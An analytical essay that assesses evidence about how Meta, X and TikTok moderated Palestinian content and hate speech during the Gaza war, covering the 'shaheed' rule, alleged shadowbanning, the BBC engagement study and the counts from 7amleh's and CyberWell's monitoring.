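On 17 October 2023 an explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza City killed many people. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike, and the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Islamic Jihad. The next day Biddle (2023) reported in *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It's Too Sexual* that Instagram and Facebook were rejecting a picture said to show the aftermath and telling users that it broke the rules on nudity or sexual activity. Other users had posted similar pictures without trouble.

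Meta does not appear to have explained these removals. A classifier may have mistaken injured people's bare skin for nudity, and matching software may then have removed copies of the same picture. That would explain why one image kept disappearing while similar ones stayed up. A reviewer could also have chosen the wrong rule, with the same effect.

This was a moderation error, unlike those in the translation and the stickers, and it removed a picture of a major news event that people were trying to share. It was also a cruder mistake than the removal of the Al-Shifa video a few weeks later, because in that case Meta's software applied a rule that plausibly covered the footage.

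### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta's moderators removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" to refer to someone on the company's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) list. They were following a written policy that treated this use as praise, so the removals were not a malfunction. The policy's usual exceptions did not apply, even to news reports. "Shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers use it much more widely, including for people who die in accidents or as unexpected victims of violence.

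Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020, but staff could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. It told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also conceded that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that did not praise anyone, particularly by Arabic speakers.

The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel, and it delayed publication to check whether its advice still made sense in wartime. In March 2024 it concluded that the advice still held, and called for an end to the blanket ban. It advised Meta to remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event that Meta had designated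 as an attack. Even then, the exception for news reporting should apply.

The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the opinion in *A step in the right direction*, but CyberWell warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that looser rules would let through more content supporting terrorism. It urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its ban on glorifying violence.

Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and calls for violence against people. To find out what the Board's shorter list of three would miss, it tested the new guidance on a sample of real posts. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. On 2 July 2024 the company committed to adopting the Board's advice in full, but the announcement does not say when moderators began applying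 the new rule.

In the 2026 study of 7or's records, Cristiano found 17 cases involving the word and judged Meta's action unfair in 12 of them. One was a man's tribute to his mother, who had died in Deir al-Balah in Gaza. In the English translation, the word appears only in a mention of the "martyrs' tent" where he could say goodbye to her. Another was a farewell to Sameh Aqtash, who had no ties to any listed group and was shot dead in the West Bank shortly after returning from earthquake relief work in Turkey.

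The old rule should not have affected either post, because it applied only to people on the list. Meta said it did not remove the word when used for anyone else. These look like mistakes in applying the rule, perhaps because moderators or software had come to treat the word itself as suspicious.

None of the 17 cases dates from July 2024 or later. At the earlier rate, about seven more would be expected by December 2025, so their absence is unlikely to be chance if people kept reporting as before. It doesn't mean the problem disappeared. The study also describes an April 2025 Ramallah News post about the funeral of a "martyr" in Nablus. Meta removed the post, then restored it on appeal. Cristiano discusses it as an example of wrongly moderated news, and the word "martyr" may have had nothing to do with the removal.

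Seventeen cases, about 0.5% of those in the study, is also very few for what Meta considered its most-removed word. Most submissions included no image of the post, so the researchers could have missed the word in many of them, both before and after the change. Many removals probably also affected people in other countries who had never heard of 7or.

### Do repeated bugs amount to bias?

7amleh argues that failures that repeatedly harm Palestinians are structural, even if Meta presents each one as an isolated mistake. Bhatia similarly told 404 Media that Meta had repeatedly deployed models with "glitches, disproportionately affecting the same users". The Middle East Institute argues that apologies are not enough when the failures recur. KERO's *Meta apologizes after auto translation adds 'terrorist' to profiles* includes Meta's usual denial of deliberate suppression.

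An alternative explanation is that Meta makes mistakes about everyone, and that journalists and campaigners in autumn 2023 were looking for the ones about Palestinians. Some evidence supports this. Meta told The Markup that a bug in Instagram Stories that October had affected users worldwide, whatever they posted about. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that Meta's software also removed a video that appeared to show Hamas kidnapping a woman on 7 October.

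A random fault is a reasonable explanation for the hospital pictures, since a nudity classifier could misread injured people anywhere. It is a poor explanation for the translation and the stickers, where the output itself is evidence of bias. A random fault would be unlikely to add "terrorists" to "Palestinian". If the same tools also produced insults about Iraqis or Afghans and nobody reported it, Meta's bias would be wider.

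Meta's explanations also deserve some caution. After the Al-Aqsa errors of May 2021, Facebook said its algorithms had confused the mosque with an armed group (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), but BSR traced at least part of the problem to a contractor's employee.

None of this shows that anyone at Meta wanted its tools to portray Palestinians as terrorists. The "shaheed" rule is better evidence of unequal treatment than any of the bugs, because Meta wrote it, suspected from 2020 that it was removing harmless speech by Arabic speakers, and kept it until 2024. The Board also asked Meta to publish figures on how well its DOI classifiers work in different languages. These would help show whether Arabic speakers still face more errors than others, but Meta replied that it did not intend to "collect and share this data".

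## Hidden limits on reach, and moderation on TikTok and X

Many Palestinian users complain that far fewer people see their posts, even though the posts stay up and Meta sends no notice. They call this shadowbanning. It is harder to prove than the removal of a post, which users usually notice.

### How a post loses its audience

Meta can cut a post's reach without removing it. It can rank the post lower in followers' feeds or stop recommending it to everyone else. In October 2023, it began withholding recommendations at lower scores. On Instagram, it can place an account's stories, which disappear after a day, at the end of the row, where fewer people see them. It can also leave the account out of search results or switch off features that bring in new viewers, such as live video and joint posts.

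Meta does not deny lowering the reach of posts that break no rule. Cristiano quotes Meta describing such content as "problematic or otherwise low quality", with clickbait and repetitive comments among the examples. Users can sometimes see the restriction. Early in the war, Meta barred Gaza journalist Motaz Azaiza from going live and stopped showing his account to people who didn't follow him. He sent 7amleh screenshots.

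In its November 2023 briefing, 7amleh observed that many users called it "shadow-banning" when Meta was applying different restrictions to different people. The examples it listed included low views on stories, blocked comments and new default settings on Facebook.

Meta had announced some of these changes. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily changing Facebook comment settings amid Israel-Hamas war*, Meta allowed only friends and established followers to comment on new public Facebook posts by people "in the region". Meta said this would protect people from unwelcome comments and that it would notify them. It also stopped showing the first comment or two under posts in the feed. 7amleh wrote that the new setting also limited who could read public posts, but Engadget mentions only a limit on commenting.

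Meta blamed the fall in story views on the worldwide bug in Instagram Stories, which it admitted had "significantly reduced" their reach. The bug also affected re-shared posts, so people who mostly shared others' posts would have lost more of their audience than people who posted their own. 7amleh had noticed low views among influencers who shared news from other pages, so both sides may have been describing the same fault. But Meta said in October that it had fixed the bug, so the bug can't explain losses that lasted for months.

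### View counts and appeals

In the 2026 study of 7or's records, Cristiano counts 2 cases of shadowbanning before 7 October 2023 and 56 after, and concludes that Meta increasingly relies on less visible restrictions. But the study has a separate category for reduced distribution, and those cases fell from 57 to 38. Cristiano's definition of shadowbanning includes reduced reach, so some complaints could have gone into either category. Combined, the two categories rose from 59 cases to 94, or from about 1.8 a month to 3.5, a much smaller increase than in shadowbanning alone. Part of that increase may come from users learning the term "shadowbanning" and looking for signs of it.

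Cristiano suspects that the true number is much higher because shadowbanning is hard to detect. That is plausible, but the same difficulty makes a trend hard to establish. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, 7amleh wrote that platforms were relying more on shadowbanning and reduced distribution, yet reduced distribution accounted for only 6 of the 85 acts of censorship it listed.

The evidence in individual cases is often a low view count. One case concerned an Instagram account with 214,000 followers and a video that had reached 12 million views. Instagram showed the owner no restriction, but views of the account's videos about Palestine suddenly fell, and Cristiano infers a hidden limit. This is weak evidence, because audiences usually shrink after a hit. It would be stronger if the account's videos on other subjects had kept their viewers. The owner also told Meta's support chat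 about a block on joint posts that did not appear in the account's list of restrictions, and the chat advised the owner to "be patient". If the owner's report was accurate, the list was incomplete.

Another activist had about 68,000 followers but very few story views. Meta reversed its action after an appeal, which Cristiano treats as an admission that it had reduced the account's reach. This case is better evidence because Meta apparently found something to reverse. But Meta may have lifted some other restriction, and it gave no clear explanation in about two-thirds of the study's restored cases.

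Adnan Barq, a content creator from Jerusalem, gave one of the 20 testimonies in 7amleh's *Erased and Suppressed* (2024). Barq's stories had 20,000 to 30,000 views before the war and 3,000 to 7,000 after it began. Instagram had also blocked Barq from making joint posts. In January 2024 Barq emailed a Meta employee, who replied a week later that the feature had stopped working because Meta had wrongly removed some of Barq's content. The part of the email that 7amleh quotes doesn't mention story views. Barq's case shows that users can lose a feature that brings in viewers when Meta removes their content by mistake, and that they may learn why only by finding the right person to ask.

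### "Active and unrestricted"

In 273 of 7amleh's appeals, Meta replied that the account was "active and unrestricted". Some of the users still reported limits. One wrote that Facebook would not let them post or comment, only use Messenger. Cristiano's text describes an increase in these replies after October 2023, but the study's table shows a fall, from 172 (10.0% of appeals) to 101 (9.4%).

Some restrictions may have expired while 7amleh waited for an answer. One of the four users Cristiano quotes had just recovered their account, which is consistent with Meta's reply. Meta's staff may also have checked only for suspensions and blocked features. In that case, 7amleh could not distinguish a user whose posts Meta had ranked lower from a user with no penalty, because both would get the same reply.

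### The BBC's analysis of news pages

The strongest evidence of a wider loss of audience comes from a BBC comparison of Palestinian news pages with others. According to Notebookcheck, BBC News Arabic collected data from 20 prominent Facebook pages of Palestinian outlets and found that engagement (usually reactions, comments and shares) had fallen by 77% since the Hamas attack. The analysis covered more than 100,000 posts, and engagement rose on similar pages in Israel and neighbouring Arabic-speaking countries (Maxwell School's *Thorson Speaks With BBC News About How Meta Restricts News* (2024)). Silicon UK's *Facebook ‘Restricted’ Palestinian News Content* names Sky News Arabia and Al Jazeera among the Arabic-language sources in the comparison.

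The comparison makes a general loss of interest in war news an unlikely explanation, but it is less useful for ruling out changes that affected Palestinian audiences in particular. Many followers of Palestinian outlets presumably live in Gaza, where *#Hashtag Palestine 2024* (Qa'adan, 2025) counts at least 15 complete communications outages during the war. People without a connection can't react to a post. Others may have been afraid to react. Qa'adan cites a 7amleh survey in which half of the young Palestinian respondents said they had reduced their online activity because of platforms' moderation.

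Palestine TV, which has 5.8 million Facebook followers, gave the BBC its own figures showing that the number of people seeing its posts had dropped by 60% (Middle East Eye's *Meta censorship is having a 'devastating' impact on Palestinian news sources*). Engagement can fall without a drop in reach, but these figures measure reach directly. If Palestine TV's engagement fell by the average of 77%, lost viewers would explain most of the decline, and the people who still saw its posts would have reacted about 40% less often. This is only one outlet, and outages in Gaza would also have reduced its reach.

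Meta called any suggestion of deliberate suppression "unequivocally false", according to Arab News' *Facebook restricts war-related content in Palestinian territories, BBC investigation claims* (2024). It told Middle East Eye that it had taken temporary measures during the conflict and that its broader policies on recommendations and demotion "can impact pages like this". Meta therefore denies intent but accepts that its systems may reduce the reach of such pages. The BBC's figures are good evidence that Palestinian outlets lost much of their audience, but they can't show how much of the loss Meta caused, let alone what it intended. Qa'adan nonetheless treats them as proof that Meta targeted Palestinian content.

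### Political content, mass reports and governments

Some of the lost reach may have come from rules that apply to everyone. Meta has limited recommendations of political content unless users change a setting, and Cristiano argues that this works much like shadowbanning for people who post about Palestine. This limit would make new viewers less likely to find an account, but it would not explain why existing followers stopped seeing someone's stories, or why engagement rose on Israeli news pages that also cover politics.

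Other users can also harm an account by coordinating reports against it. Cristiano describes an Israeli anti-Zionist activist whose account Meta suspended four times. Before one suspension, other Israeli users had shared the activist's profile and urged people to report it. The screenshots show the campaign but not that it caused the suspension. Even if Meta judges every report by the same rules, more reports lead to more reviews, and so to more permitted posts being removed by mistake.

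7amleh cites a Drop Site News investigation, based on leaked data, which found that Meta had granted 94% of the Israeli government's takedown requests since 7 October 2023 and removed more than 90,000 posts. The high rate could mean that Meta defers to Israel or that Israel mostly reports clear violations, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the posts.

The practice continued in 2026. In *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*, Biddle (2026) reports that Israel asked Meta to remove posts supporting Iran, mourning its leader or showing missile impacts, and that Meta agreed in some cases. Some requests claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it broke Israeli law. Meta said it assesses all content against its policies, whoever reports it. Those policies, however, restrict praise for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Meta lists as a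 dangerous organisation, but not praise for the Israeli or US military.

A successful request removes a post instead of lowering its rank. But the removal can bring a strike, and BSR found in 2022 that strikes reduced users' reach. Some people who believe Meta has shadowbanned them may therefore be seeing the delayed effects of a removal.

### X: fewer removals, more hate speech

7amleh's main complaint about X is the hateful Hebrew content that stays online. The cases that people reported by hand in 2024, which Qa'adan lists by platform, show how different the complaints are:

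| Platform | Censorship of Palestinians | Hateful or harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 428 | 255 |
| Facebook | 163 | 527 |
| TikTok | 166 | 11 |
| X | 9 | 1,834 |
| All platforms, including others | 797 | 2,779 |

One of the few complaints of censorship on X concerned Palestine Action US, an activist group, in October 2023. 7amleh reports that a "glitch" stopped the group's account from gaining followers. Users noticed and protested, and three days later the account began to grow again, soon passing 200,000 followers. Anyone could see the frozen follower count, so the restriction is better documented than most claims of shadowbanning. X might have limited the account on purpose, or an anti-spam system might have reacted to a sudden rush of new followers.

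X later suspended some journalists and left-wing activists who supported Palestine, then restored all their accounts after an outcry, according to Qa'adan. In 2024, X extended its abuse policy to posts that deny violent attacks or mass murder. Qa'adan feared that X would use the change against Palestinians, but gave no example of it doing so.

X seldom explains its actions to 7amleh. Of the 2,442 reports of hateful content that 7amleh raised with companies in 2024, 1,979 were still under review when Qa'adan wrote. Qa'adan blames this on X's reluctance to answer human rights organisations.

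### What the Violence Indicator counts

7amleh's largest figures come from the Violence Indicator, its language model for finding Hebrew posts that are hateful or violent towards Palestinians. *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025) explains that the indicator collects X posts containing words or hashtags from a list of hateful and violent terms. On Facebook, it collects posts and comments from hundreds of chosen pages. Classifiers then predict whether each text is hateful and what motivated it, and large language models sort it into finer categories.

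7amleh's staff labelled the training data (7amleh). Salahat and Qadi estimate that the system is 84% accurate, but don't say how they tested it or how many of its errors are false alarms.

| Period | Hebrew posts flagged |
|---|---|
| 7–18 October 2023 | 103,000 of 120,000 collected |
| 6 October to early November 2023 | Over 590,000, mostly on X |
| All of 2023 | About 10 million |
| All of 2024 | 12.48 million, 79% on X |
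| All of 2025 | 125,947, nearly 90% on X |

By December 2024 the total since the start of the war had passed 15 million, according to 7amleh (2024). The annual count then fell by 99%, though hate speech almost certainly did not fall that much. 7amleh was probably gathering far fewer posts, because X had changed its data access rules in January 2024 and collection became more expensive that September. The counts therefore can't show whether hostility rose or fell from one year to the next.

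Even the increase in hateful or violent posts after 7 October 2023 looks smaller than 7amleh describes. 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* calls the increase "unprecedented" and gives an average of 23 such posts a minute after the attack. But Salahat and Qadi report about 7 million posts from January to September 2023, or about 18 a minute. If 7amleh collected posts in the same way throughout, the rate rose by about 30%.

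The first count, from 7amleh (2023), is the easiest to assess because it includes the number of posts collected. The model flagged 86% of them, which mainly shows that the search had already selected hostile language. If the model was 84% accurate on this batch, it misjudged about 19,200 posts, and at least 83,800 of the flagged posts were hateful or violent by 7amleh's definition. The indicator very probably finds a great deal of real hostility.

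That is still not a count of verified violations. 7amleh's definition of hate speech includes hatred based on political opinion, which platforms' hate speech rules generally don't cover. About 70% of the posts flagged in 2024 had a political motive. "Terrorists", "massacre" and "idiot" were among the most common words, and many posts named Hamas. The model might therefore flag an Israeli's angry post about the Hamas attack even if the post broke none of X's rules.

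X's share of the total is also uncertain. Salahat and Qadi conclude that X doesn't moderate violent Hebrew content at all, noting that only 37% of Israeli internet users are on X, compared with 87% on Facebook. But 7amleh searched X for hateful words and Facebook by page, which would make X look worse even if the two were equally hostile. Reports people submitted by hand support the comparison better, since X accounted for two-thirds of them in 2024.

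### TikTok

In 2024, 7amleh received far more complaints about censorship on TikTok than about hateful content there. It had earlier judged that TikTok cooperated better than other platforms. In November 2023, 7amleh wrote that TikTok had restored several prominent accounts, including that of Mondoweiss, a news site that covers Palestine, after pressure from civil society groups. TikTok had also removed much of the Hebrew incitement that these groups reported, though 7amleh thought it still did too little about Hebrew content.

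A company that responds well to complaints can still make many mistakes. In 2024, 7amleh recorded slightly more censorship cases on TikTok than on Facebook. These counts don't show which platform was more restrictive without figures for how much Palestinians posted on each.

Complaints about hateful content on TikTok have since increased. 7amleh recorded 11 cases of hateful or harmful content there in all of 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, it counted 150 cases on TikTok. At least 65 of these must have been something other than censorship, because 7amleh listed only 85 acts of censorship across all platforms. If those 65 resembled the other cases it recorded, most were hate speech or incitement.

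American legislators made the opposite complaint, accusing TikTok of spreading pro-Hamas content to young people. Congress voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, officially on national security grounds. 7amleh believes the main reason was the visibility of pro-Palestinian posts, and worries that TikTok's new American owners will suppress them. So far this is a prediction, and 7amleh's annual report for 2025 does not measure any change since the sale.

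### Complaints about antisemitic posts

CyberWell, which tracks online antisemitism, also accuses the platforms of leaving hateful content up. *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* (CyberWell, 2026) reports that TikTok removed 88.8% of the antisemitic posts CyberWell identified in 2025, Meta 57.3% and X 29.5%. TikTok's rate had risen from 65.1% the year before, while X's had fallen from 54.2%. In a later set of posts that June, CyberWell (2026) found that TikTok removed 80%, Meta 59% and X none.

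These figures share some of the weaknesses of 7amleh's. CyberWell chooses the posts and decides what is antisemitic, and it has a direct channel to TikTok and Meta that ordinary users lack. YouTube's removal rate nearly doubled in the year CyberWell gained such a channel there, and CyberWell attributes the increase to it. Platforms may remove a smaller share of the posts that other users report. AKVAH, which also monitors antisemitism, reported posts to Facebook and TikTok between August and December 2025 and found that neither consistently removed even direct threats.

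On X, however, 7amleh and CyberWell largely agree. They have opposite sympathies and look at hatred of different groups, but both single out X for leaving hateful posts up. The company prefers to limit a post's visibility instead of removing it, a policy it calls "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". CyberWell found that the antisemitic posts it had flagged still collected almost 30 million views, and 7amleh complained in 2023 that warning labels left dangerous posts online.

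Their complaints about Meta are also compatible, because Meta can remove a Palestinian journalist's report by mistake and leave an antisemitic post up on the same day. A reader can't use CyberWell's removal rates to estimate how many permitted posts Meta takes down, or 7amleh's complaints to estimate how much antisemitism it misses.
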